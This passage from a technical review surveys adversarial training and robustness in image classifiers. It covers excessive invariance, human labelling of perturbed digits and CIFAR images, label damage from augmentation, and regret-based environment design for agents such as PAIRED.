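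AFLite is another way to make training harder. It removes examples that simple models classify easily, on the theory that these are likely to contain spurious clues. Discarding easy examples can leave too little variety, and in these experiments AFLite kept only 10% of the data. It reduced both kinds of robustness in digit recognition and in question answering, where average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell from 32.9% to 21.4%. In natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy on unfamiliar tests rose from 61.7% to 65.8%, but accuracy on familiar data fell from 89.6% to 62.6%.

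Gokhale and colleagues also found that increasing the amount of training data improved both accuracy on unseen digits and resistance to attack. This doesn't show that improving one would improve the other if the amount of data stayed the same.

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, tried to reduce the loss of accuracy caused by adversarial training. Their largest version trains three copies of a network: one on clean images, one on ℓ∞ attacks and one on ℓ₂ attacks. It keeps a running average of their weights and, later in training, periodically resets all three copies to that average.

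On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 75.2% under standard adversarial training to 77.8%, and a larger network's from 74.8% to 79.6%. The comparison doesn't include ordinary training, so the results don't show how much adversarial training itself helped.

Taori and colleagues' distinction between accuracy and robustness helps interpret these results. The ResNet-18 also became more accurate on clean images, from 84.3% to 88.0%, but its drop under corruption grew from 9.1 to 10.3 points. Its better score on corrupted images may therefore come entirely from better general accuracy. The larger network's drop shrank from 12.5 to 10.0 points, which is better evidence of a gain in robustness.

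MSD, another method in the same comparison, trains against several types of attack. With the ResNet-18, it resisted attacks slightly better than standard adversarial training on average across the two norms, but scored only 45.8% on the corrupted images. Testing at one severity is also risky. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) found that a model's advantage under one degree of shift may not carry over to a slightly stronger shift of the same type, even for large pretrained models.

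### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

"Out-of-distribution" research also includes a different task, recognising that an input is unfamiliar. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) separates covariate shifts, where inputs come from a different domain, from semantic shifts, where they belong to different classes. If a digit classifier trained on MNIST is given a photo of a 7 on a house, it should answer "7". If it is given the letter K, none of its ten answers is correct, and it should flag the image. A model can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

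Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, studied the second task by combining 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways, with 21 detection methods. Each detector gives an image a score and flags it as unfamiliar if the score falls below a threshold. The eight test sets contained no ImageNet classes and ranged from similar-looking objects to handwritten digits.

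The measure of detection was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50%. Detection improved with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50. It then declined slightly as augmentation and other modern training methods raised accuracy further.

Adversarially trained networks made up most of the low-accuracy group in this comparison. Training with small attack budgets made little difference to detection, but training with the largest budgets reduced classification accuracy to about 55% and detection AUROC from about 89% to between 71% and 74%.

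One reason is that adversarial training narrows the gaps between a network's class scores, which many detectors rely on. The simplest detector treats low confidence as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. Its AUROC was 90.7% when the network had classified the familiar images correctly, but only 67.7% when it had misclassified them. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers of the network, scored 89.7% in both cases.

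The match between training method and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either factor did alone. A developer who adds adversarial examples to training therefore needs to retest the detector with the new model. Krumpl and colleagues limited their main study to one architecture to isolate the effect of training. A preliminary check on vision transformers, a different type of network, supported their main findings.

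## Labelling studies: perturbations that change the right answer

The main risk of an adversarial search is concept change, as when the search turns a 3 into an 8 but keeps the stored label "3". A model that correctly answers "8" then has a high loss, as does one that misreads a 3 on a strange background, so a high loss alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) includes this distinction in its definition of an adversarial perturbation, which excludes any perturbation that changes the true label. By that definition, the 3 that became an 8 is mislabelled. Applying the definition requires knowing the true label of the altered image, so several groups have asked people to label such images.

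### Too sensitive and too invariant

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) described two opposite errors. A model can be too sensitive, changing its answer when the right answer has not changed, or too invariant, keeping its answer when the right answer has changed. Ordinary adversarial examples exploit excessive sensitivity, and *invariance-based* adversarial examples exploit excessive invariance.

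"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" studies this invariance using an image classifier that can also run backwards. The classifier turns an image into class scores and a remainder that plays no part in the prediction. The researchers combined the scores from one image with the remainder from another, then ran the network backwards to produce a new image. The new image looked like the second, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A gradient-based version of the attack had the same effect on a ResNet-152, so the unusual architecture was not the cause.

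Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training loss, which rewards a model for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it. In one version of their shiftMNIST test, each training image has one added pixel whose position identifies the digit, and the test images lack this pixel. An ordinary ResNet made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8% of the test images.

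Their remedy adds a second classifier to predict the label from the remainder, and trains the network to keep label information out of the remainder. This lowered the reversible network's error from 57.1% to 34.7%. When background texture revealed the digit instead, the error fell from 73.7% to 60.0%. These are gains under correlation shift, but the error rates are still very high for MNIST.

None of those networks was adversarially trained. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that training a classifier to be robust to small perturbations makes it more vulnerable to invariance-based examples. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explained why and tested the claim with human labellers.

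### Why a limit on distance forces a trade-off

Let f(x) be the model's answer for an image x, and let 𝒪(x) be the answer people would give. Start from an image that the model classifies correctly, and let x* be an altered version within distance ε of it. Then

$$\text{sensitivity example: } f(x^*)\ne f(x),\qquad \text{invariance example: } f(x^*)=f(x)\ \text{ but }\ \mathcal O(x^*)\ne\mathcal O(x)$$

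The first definition assumes that no change within ε alters the human answer. In the second, people must see another real class in x*, so an unreadable smudge doesn't count.

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 19, and so does adding random noise that people can hardly see. A model that keeps its answer under every change of that size must therefore label the pineapple a goldfinch.

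The same conflict arises whenever the distance does not match human judgement. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters an image's correct class. If the training limit is below ε*, the model may still fail on larger changes that are harmless. If the limit is above ε*, the permitted set includes images of another class, and training gives them the original label.

A distance avoids the conflict only if every image of the same class is closer to x than any image of a different class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With this distance for digits, someone could pick one labelled example of each digit and correctly label any new image by finding the nearest example. A new 3 would always be closer to the example 3 than to any other example. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives a suitable distance, which is 0 between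 two images of the same class and 1 otherwise.

This applies to the feature distance of Volpi and colleagues as well as to pixel distances. A network whose features gave a perfect distance would already solve the task and wouldn't need augmentation. The proof doesn't rule out using a distance that ranks some pairs of images wrongly, as long as the limit is small enough to exclude any change of class. But a limit that small may also exclude a new background.

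### Turning one digit into another

To find small changes that alter the human answer, Tramèr and colleagues started from real digits of other classes. For an 8, the attack works as follows:

1. Take the training digits that are not 8s, and make copies of them rotated by up to 20°, shifted by up to six pixels, sheared by up to 20% and resized by up to 50%.
2. Find the copy closest to the original 8. Suppose it is a 3.
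3. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range, and group those pixels into clusters.
4. Apply different subsets of the clusters to the 8.
5. Score how natural each result looks with a generative model, and use the scores to choose one.

Successful examples changed a median of 25 of the 784 pixels. A second version of the attack can change every pixel, but each by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. It moves the original towards a digit of a chosen class as far as that limit allows. Neither version uses the classifier under test, so the same images can test any classifier.

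One member of the team also altered 50 test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limits. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. Everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

| Permitted change | Method | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
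| A small number of pixels | Automatic | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | Automatic | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | By hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | Automatic | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | By hand | 88% |

Mądry and colleagues used the limit of 0.3 for MNIST, so some perturbations within a standard training limit already change the class. The hand-made examples show that the automatic attack misses many such changes at 0.4. The detailed counts for the first row contain an error, since 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without consensus add up to 107, not 100.

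### Robust models that keep the old answer

Tramèr and colleagues then tested classifiers on the images whose human label had changed. The table shows the percentage of these images to which each classifier gave the new human label.

| Classifier | Few pixels | Up to 0.3 | Up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 80 | 33 | 51 |
| Adversarial training, up to 0.3 per pixel | 56 | 0 | 16 |
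| Adversarial training, Euclidean distance up to 2 | 27 | 5 | 19 |
| Binary-ABS, a different robust design | 47 | 0 | 8 |

Every robust classifier did worse than the ordinary one in every column. The ordinary classifier was itself far from perfect, and the columns are based on few images, but most of the gaps are large.

They also trained a series of networks with limits from 0 to 0.4 per pixel. The higher the limit, the less often the network agreed with people about the changed digits. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one, so using a small limit doesn't fully prevent the problem.

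The harm also extended further beyond the training limit than the benefit did. A network trained with a limit of 0.3 kept the original label on 92% of attacked digits at that limit but on only 7% at 0.4. Excessive invariance, however, persisted beyond the limit, as a network trained with a limit of 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on perturbations of 0.3 and above that changed the digit's class.

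The most striking results are for a defence that is mathematically certified to keep the original label on at least 87% of the MNIST test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically generated examples at that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time and matched the human label 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the hand-made examples, it matched the human label only 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

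The proof behind the certificate is correct, but it defines the right answer as the original label. People changed their answer on 37% of the automatically generated examples and 88% of the hand-made ones. A model that never changed its answer would therefore agree with people on about 63% and 12% of these examples, respectively, and the measured agreement was close to these figures.

Some evidence points the other way. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work which found that it is hard to find two images of different classes with nearly the same final scores in robust models, although Jacobsen and colleagues showed that it is easy in ordinary ones. Tramèr and colleagues consider this compatible with their own result, because theirs concerns the final decision under small changes. Adversarial training might therefore produce richer features and still make decisions too rigid. That would fit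 Salman and colleagues' finding that features from adversarially trained networks transfer well to new tasks.

Larger perturbations are less well understood. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large perturbations that leave a model's answer unchanged, and calls it an open question whether robustness to small perturbations extends to these large ones.

### A toy model of an over-robust feature

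Excessive invariance has little effect on ordinary test scores. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the test set contains few images close to another class. Tramèr and colleagues use a small model to explain how a classifier can exploit this.

Each input has a feature x₁, which is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. A second feature x₂ is +1 or −1. Among all possible inputs, x₂ agrees with the true label barely more than half the time. Collecting and cleaning a dataset removes unusual inputs, which strengthens the correlation:

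$$P\big(x_2\text{ agrees with the label}\big)=\frac12\Big(1+\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\Big)$$

With α = 0.1, the agreement is 95.5%. (The full model also has many weak features and a little label noise, which don't matter here.)

A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ keeps its 95.5% accuracy, measured by the stored labels, against an adversary that may change each feature by up to 0.99. The adversary can push x₂ from 1 down to 0.01, which leaves its sign unchanged. It can also push x₁ from 0.5 to −0.49, which reverses the true label. Measured by the true label of the altered input, the classifier's worst-case accuracy is zero.

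Adversarial training actively favours this classifier. Take a linear model with score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and positive weights, and an example with x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 1 and label +1. After the worst change of size ε, the score is

$$(0.5-\varepsilon)\,w_1+(1-\varepsilon)\,w_2$$

At ε = 0.99 the score is −0.49w₁ + 0.01w₂, so any weight on x₁, the feature that determines the answer, makes the score worse. At ε = 0.4, which is too small to change any true label, the score is 0.1w₁ + 0.6w₂. Weight on x₁ still helps, but a unit of it adds only one-sixth as much as a unit on x₂, compared with half as much when there is no attack. This may be why the digit networks trained with small perturbation limits also became too invariant.

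Natural shifts can also do damage, even without a deliberate attack. With the value Tramèr and colleagues suggest for the weak correlation, x₂ agrees with the label 50.5% of the time in the uncleaned data, so a classifier that was 95.5% accurate and very robust on the cleaned data would do little better than chance after a natural shift. MNIST has real features of this kind, such as the number of bright pixels, which is fairly good evidence of an 8 in MNIST and withstands changes of 0.4 per pixel, but is presumably weak evidence of an 8 in handwriting generally.

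### When a search against a model changes the class

Tramèr and colleagues set out to change the answer people would give, whereas the search used in training only tries to raise a model's loss. Early evidence suggested that such searches mostly don't change the class. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) describes a study in which 349 people looked at MNIST digits altered to fool a network and could still recognise the great majority of them. Ordinary networks are so easy to fool that a search can succeed without changing the digit.

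An attack on a more robust network has fewer easy ways to raise the loss, and one that remains is to change the object in the image. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 73.7% accuracy under a standard set of attacks. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, and they fooled the network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images.

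Three team members and GPT-4 labelled those 2,629 images. An image counted as valid if two of the four gave its stored label, or if one person gave that label with high confidence. By this test, 727 images no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of these, most of the human labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network, for example because a cat now looked like a bird. The others showed no clear object.

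More than a quarter of the network's apparent failures were therefore images with doubtful labels. If people correctly labelled every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90%. Three labellers from one team are too few for a precise estimate, and some of the small original photographs were also hard to recognise. But the labellers' accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, so difficult originals explain only some of their errors.

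It is unclear how often the weaker searches used in training do the same. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse that looks like either a horse or a dog after the ten-step attack they used in training, but one example doesn't establish that this is common. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) also questions the usual assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the perceived class. Searches for new environments permit far larger changes, but the main results for M-ADA, AdvST and the method of Volpi and colleagues are accuracies on unseen data, which don't measure how many altered images still fit their labels.

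*SCOOTER* (2025) collected more than 30,000 crowd ratings and found that people easily distinguish authentic photographs from images made by attacks without a pixel limit. That matters to an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, but it doesn't show whether the attacks change the correct label. For a developer who wants new training images, an obviously altered picture of a dog is a good example as long as it still shows a dog.

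### Label damage from ordinary augmentation

Random augmentation can also make labels wrong. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, studied random resized cropping, which cuts out part of a photograph and enlarges it. The standard ImageNet setting allows crops as small as 8% of the image. A small crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car". Training on such crops teaches the model to call wheels cars, which lowers its accuracy on the class "wheel".

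Researchers trained ResNet-50 networks with different minimum crop sizes and looked at the classes where the strongest cropping lowered accuracy most. They left out animals, whose ImageNet labels are especially unreliable, and sorted the confusions into four types.

| Type of confusion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar kinds of object | 53% | Frying pan and wok |
| Different objects that often appear together | 21% | Academic gown and mortarboard |
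| Names with almost the same meaning | 16% | Sunglass and sunglasses |
| Unrelated objects | 10% | Bath towel and pillow |

Only some of these are real mistakes, such as taking a bath towel for a pillow. Others, such as answering "sunglasses" for "sunglass", are not meaningful errors. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even if two would be correct. When Kirichenko and colleagues used newer annotations that accept every plausible label, the average accuracy drop in the 50 worst classes shrank from 5 points to 1, and the number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37.

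Cropping can do much more damage when training has no labels to correct it. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) links training images whose altered versions overlap. With very strong cropping, 87.6% of the links joined images of different classes, and a simple classifier using the learned features reached only 29% accuracy.

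Turning one class into another is not the only risk. Ratner, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation*, argue that transformations chosen by a developer will almost never turn a plane into a car but may well turn it into an unrecognisable image. They replace the usual assumption that the label y survives every sequence of transformations h with a weaker one:

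$$y\big(h(x)\big)\in\{\,y(x),\;y_\varnothing\,\}$$

Here y_∅ is a "null class" for images that no longer show anything useful. To illustrate, they searched random sequences of transformations for the one that, according to a trained model, best moved a CIFAR-10 image into another class. The resulting images rarely resembled the target class, but many no longer looked like normal images.

This partly supports methods like AdvST, which search over named operations, because such operations seem less likely than free pixel changes to produce a convincing wrong class. But Ratner and colleagues point out that their transformations came from a fixed set and were not adversarially selected, so the weaker assumption may fail when a search targets the classifier directly.

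### Choosing safer changes

One remedy is to vary irrelevant features so that the model can't rely on them. In the toy model, randomising x₂ leaves x₁ as the only useful feature. Tramèr and colleagues tried a version of this on MNIST. For each training digit, they made ten copies with small random rotations and shifts, attacked each copy, and trained on the hardest one.

Adding rotations and shifts to adversarial training made networks agree with people about changed digits more often. It also made robustness to large pixel changes harder to achieve, as expected if those changes alter the class. But networks trained with large perturbation limits still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. This approach also requires developers to know which features are irrelevant, and if they know that, they can vary those features without an adversarial search.

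Another option is to set a separate limit on the change for each class. For digits, the limits could allow larger rotations of a 4 than of a 6. However, it is hard to choose the right classes to protect. An earlier method stopped augmenting the ImageNet classes that strong cropping had harmed, but in Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, this lowered accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes from 53.9% to 43.0%.

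Kirichenko and colleagues instead weakened the cropping of images in classes like "car", which the model had started to predict too often. For each class, they chose the crop strength that minimised the sum of false positives (images of other classes given this label) and false negatives (images of this class given another label). Adjusting 50 of the 1,000 classes raised accuracy on the worst-affected classes to 56.3% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

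Milder cropping for every class would have raised accuracy on the affected classes to 59.1%, but lowered overall accuracy by about two points. The class-specific version therefore recovers a little under half of the loss with almost no drop in overall accuracy. It requires labelled images and several trained models to count the errors at each cropping strength. Error counts from one environment can't show which classes will be confused in another.

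### Changing the label instead

If a change makes an image ambiguous, the developer can make its label less certain. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (Siedel et al., 2025) describes a method that lowers the target confidence as the augmentation gets stronger. For instance, a lightly cropped photo of a dog might have a target of 95% "dog", and a severely cropped one 60%. Earlier work found that this allowed more aggressive cropping and improved accuracy and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). The 2025 paper reports that the benefit shrinks when developers combine several augmentations.

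Softening a label lowers its confidence but doesn't correct it. If a 3 has become a clear 8, a label of "60% 3" is better than "100% 3" but still wrong. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) therefore mixes the stored label with a model's own prediction for the altered image. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) softens labels similarly, in order to imitate human annotators' uncertainty.

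Suppose a model gives an altered image of a 3 a probability of 80% for "8" and 20% for "3". Averaging this prediction equally with the stored label, "3", gives a new training target of 60% "3" and 40% "8". The new target is better if the image now resembles an 8. If the image is still plainly a 3 on an unfamiliar background, averaging weakens a correct label on an image the model gets wrong. The adversarial search selects images on which the model and the stored label disagree, and the model's prediction alone can't show which is right.

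In *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) left the class label almost unchanged and added a second label, with 3% of the total weight, for the operation applied to the image. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and measured its error rates.

| Training | Unaltered images | Corrupted images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.9 | 58.1 | 94.1 |
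| Adversarial | 32.2 | 71.4 | 70.3 |
| Adversarial with added labels | 26.7 | 66.4 | 32.7 |

The extra labels removed about half of the damage on unaltered images and more than a third on corrupted ones, but ordinary training was still better on both. The large gain on attacked images was measured against a single type of attack, so a different attack might cause more errors. The extra label identifies only the operation, so it doesn't correct the class label when the operation changes the right class.

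A different approach accepts some bad labels but removes them from the end of training. Xu, Noy and colleagues (2020), in *WeMix*, compare the error left after training on n original examples with the error left after training on augmented ones whose labels may be wrong:

$$\text{original: } O\!\Big(\frac{L\log n}{n\mu^2}\Big),\qquad \text{augmented: } O\!\Big(\frac{\delta_y^2}{\mu}\Big)$$

L and μ describe the shape of the loss, and δ_y is the largest difference between an augmented label and the correct one. The first bound shrinks as the original dataset grows, but generating more augmented images doesn't shrink the second. Above a certain level of label error, the original data alone have the better guarantee, and that level falls as n increases. Both are upper bounds, so they suggest but don't prove which option is better. Because δ_y is a maximum, one completely wrong label raises it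 as much as thousands would.

As a remedy, *WeMix* proposes training on the augmented data first and finishing on the original data. This makes sense if the goal is accuracy on the original distribution, as it is in the paper's theory. It could backfire in unfamiliar environments, because the final stage may undo some of what the model learned from the augmented images.

### Filters that can also be wrong

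A filter can discard altered images that no longer show their class. Ratner and colleagues train one without labels. A discriminator learns to distinguish transformed images from real ones, and a generator learns to choose sequences of transformations whose results the discriminator classifies as real. A separate term rewards sequences that change the image, so that the generator doesn't just choose transformations that cancel out, such as rotating left and then right.

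Their clearest result comes from classifying tumours in mammograms as benign or malignant. Radiologists helped to design operations that cut out a tumour, alter it and place it in different tissue. Accuracy was 57.6% with no augmentation and 59.3% with random combinations of standard operations. Adding the new operations to the random combinations lowered accuracy to 53.7%, because some combinations destroyed the image. With learned sequences, the same operations gave 62.7%. In a check on MNIST, the generator also learned to avoid two shearing operations that the team had set to ruin almost every digit.

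This filter is better for adding to small datasets than for creating new environments, because it favours images that resemble the existing data. M-ADA, for example, is designed to favour images that differ from it. The discriminator could reject a correctly labelled sketch of a dog if the training data contains no sketches.

Filters can be built from large pretrained models, whose training data covers far more styles. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) uses such a filter on a test set of generated images that show ImageNet classes under gradually stronger changes, such as heavier snow. The filter combines four scores. Two use CLIP to compare the image with written descriptions, one naming only the class and the other naming both the class and the change. The other two use CLIP and DINOv2 features to compare the image with its unchanged version. The filter removes an image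 if at least two scores are too low.

On images labelled by people, this filter removed 88% of the images that no longer showed their class and 12% of those that still did. A filter based only on CLIP's text comparison removed 90% of the bad images but also 36% of the good ones. The CLIP-only filter tended to discard hard images, which made a ResNet-50 look more robust than it was. In a training set, the same bias would remove the hard images that an adversarial search is supposed to provide.

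Suppose a search produces 1,000 images and 125 of them are mislabelled. At these rates, the four-part filter would leave 770 correctly labelled images and 15 mislabelled ones, while the CLIP filter would leave 560 and about 12. Either would cut the share of wrong labels from 12.5% to about 2%, but the four-part filter would keep 210 more correctly labelled images.

Those rates come from images that nobody had selected to defeat the filter. The filter could do worse against an adversarial search, especially one that uses the filter's own gradients, because the filter is also a model with errors to exploit. Even a search that ignores the filter may produce images that are difficult for both the classifier and the filter. DCAug's rejection rule is even more vulnerable because it relies on a steadier copy of the classifier, which is likely to share the classifier's mistakes. PAPT++ avoids that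 weakness by using fixed reference images, but it doesn't check individual images.

### Asking people

Human labels are the most direct check, but their main limitation is cost. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, three labellers each classified 5,258 images over several days, while the network being studied had trained on 500 million samples. Checking every altered image at that scale is impossible. Two rounds of Volpi and colleagues' digit search add only 20,000 images, which a group of paid labellers could check.

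Larger projects could check the labels on a random sample of altered images. If 10% of all the labels are wrong, a sample of 400 would usually estimate that share to within about three percentage points. Developers could then compare search limits by their rate of wrong labels as well as by the loss they produce. They would need to repeat the check as training progresses, because a more robust model makes the search more likely to change an image's true class.

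Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images from training as well as from tests. People can also relabel them, which is better when the new class is clear. For example, a 3 that now obviously looks like an 8 can be used as a training example of an 8. Unrecognisable images have no correct label and must be removed, like unsolvable levels in a simulated world. Labellers will disagree about some cases. Tramèr and colleagues required 70% agreement before they accepted a new digit, and distinguishing a wok from a frying pan in a small crop would be harder than distinguishing digits.

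## Simulation studies: adversarially chosen environments for agents

An image classifier learns from stored labels, which can become wrong when a search alters the image because the labels stay the same. An agent in a simulated world learns from rewards, which the simulator computes again in every new situation. If an adversary moves the goal of a maze, the agent gets the full reward for reaching the new position and none for reaching the old one. The adversary can therefore change the world, including its walls, objects and starting places, without making the rewards outdated. It can still pick worlds from which the agent learns nothing, so the main question is how it should choose worlds.

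### Three ways to choose a maze

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) starts from a simulator with adjustable settings, such as the positions of the walls. A program picks the settings for each training episode, and one complete choice of settings, θ, is a *level*. The agent's policy π is its rule for choosing actions, and its return U_θ(π) is the total reward it collects in the level, with later rewards usually counting slightly less.

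Domain randomisation draws the settings at random, whatever the agent can already do. A loss-maximising adversary picks the level where the agent's return is lowest. A regret-maximising adversary picks the level where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable return:

$$\theta_{\text{loss}}=\arg\min_\theta U_\theta(\pi),\qquad \theta_{\text{regret}}=\arg\max_\theta\Big[\max_{\pi'}U_\theta(\pi')-U_\theta(\pi)\Big]$$

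Suppose there are only two mazes, and walls completely surround the goal in one of them.

| Maze | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The loss adversary picks the blocked maze, because 0 is less than 0.4. Every sequence of actions earns 0 there, so the agent can't learn which actions are better. The regret adversary picks the open maze, where the agent still has 0.5 to gain.

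In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained maze agents with a loss-maximising adversary. In most runs, about 80% of the mazes the adversary stored for training were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the mazes their standard generator produced. The resulting agents couldn't handle even ordinary mazes.

Replacing loss with regret would help a search avoid blocked mazes, but it would not protect an image search from concept change. Loss is high on both a blocked maze and a mislabelled image, for reasons that training should not try to correct. No policy can reach a walled-off goal, so regret on the blocked maze is low. A classifier can easily answer "3" for a picture of an 8, so the best achievable loss against the stored label is close to zero, and regret is about as high as the loss. The mislabelled image is also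 more harmful, because training on it pushes the model towards calling 8s 3s, whereas a blocked maze only wastes computation.

Dennis and colleagues give two small examples of how the other rules can choose a bad policy. In one, policy A earns 0 in each of two levels, while policy B earns 100 in one level and −1 in the other. Maximising the worst return selects A. Minimising the worst regret selects B, because A's worst regret is 100 and B's is 1.

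Averages can also hide failures in individual levels. Suppose a cautious policy earns 75 in each of five levels, and each of five specialists earns 100 in four levels and 0 in the remaining one. A specialist has a higher average than the cautious policy, 80 against 75, but its worst regret is 100, compared with 25 for the cautious policy.

They also prove, more generally, that if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimax regret will select such a policy, provided that the gap between the rewards for success and failure is larger than the spread of rewards within either outcome.

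### PAIRED: estimating regret with a second agent

Nobody knows the best achievable return in a newly built maze, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. Their algorithm, PAIRED, trains three networks together. The *protagonist* is the agent the developer wants, the *antagonist* is the second agent, and the *adversary* builds the mazes. One round works as follows:

1. The adversary starts with an empty grid of 13 by 13 tiles. It places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 wall blocks, one at a time.
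2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the maze several times. An agent that reaches the goal on step M of an allowed T earns 1 − 0.9M/T, and an agent that doesn't reach it earns 0.
3. PAIRED estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the adversary and the antagonist to raise this number and the protagonist to lower it.

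If the maze is unsolvable, both agents earn 0 and the adversary gains nothing. Agents earn more for solving a maze faster. With 250 steps allowed, the antagonist earns 0.91 for a maze it solves in 25 steps and 0.55 for one that takes 125. The adversary therefore gains most from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist learns to solve such mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones.

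Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist minimises its worst-case regret if training reaches a certain equilibrium, though training isn't guaranteed to get there. In that equilibrium, the protagonist can't improve by changing its strategy alone, and the antagonist and adversary can't improve even by changing theirs together.

The trained agents were tested on hand-designed layouts. Most methods did well on the simple ones. The table shows how often the agents solved the two hardest, over 50 trials each.

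| Test layout | PAIRED | Loss-maximising adversary | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED was clearly better, although its agents still failed most of the time. These layouts were new to the agents, but the team had expected this kind of test and had chosen the training settings by testing agents on another labyrinth and maze.

In a second experiment, an adversary applied extra forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The limit on these forces rose over 300 training iterations. At full strength, the loss-maximising adversary made the task impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero. The PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible, and the robot trained with it performed better under changes in mass and friction.

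PAIRED is hard to train. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023), Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues found that the adversary often settled too early on a narrow range of mazes. In a car-racing simulation, the protagonist fell behind the antagonist and never recovered. After five million steps, it still couldn't drive simple round tracks that the antagonist drove easily.

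They added a bonus for varied choices and made the protagonist partly imitate the antagonist. Across 12 test mazes, the average solve rate rose from 24% for the original PAIRED to 45% with the bonus and 59% with both changes. Imitation without the bonus lowered the solve rate to 18%.

Robust PLR, which has no learned maze builder, scored 64% on the same mazes. It generates levels at random, keeps those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent only on those. So in the mazes, selecting hard levels from randomly generated ones worked at least as well as learning to build them. But on car racing, the repaired PAIRED beat Robust PLR by a clear margin.

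### When the highest regret teaches nothing

An adversary that maximizes regret can also choose levels where the agent can learn nothing more. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is at the left end of one maze and the right end of the other. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong end.

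An agent that guesses at random averages a reward of 0, while the correct turn earns 1, so its regret is 1 in both mazes. An agent that always turns left has a regret of 0 in one maze and 2 in the other. No policy has a worst-case regret below 1.

If the environment also includes ordinary mazes that pay at most 0.9, regret in those mazes can't exceed 0.9, even for an agent that never reaches a goal. The regret adversary therefore keeps choosing the T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn. An agent that fails every ordinary maze still counts as optimal, because its worst-case regret is 1 and no policy can get a lower one. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*. It arises when the agent can't observe something that the best policy for the level depends on.

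Their repair solves a series of regret games:

1. Train the agent and the regret adversary as usual until neither improves.
2. Freeze the agent's behaviour in every situation it can encounter in the levels that the adversary has chosen so far.
3. Play the regret game again on the remaining levels, changing only the behaviour that is not frozen.
4. Repeat until the adversary has chosen every level.

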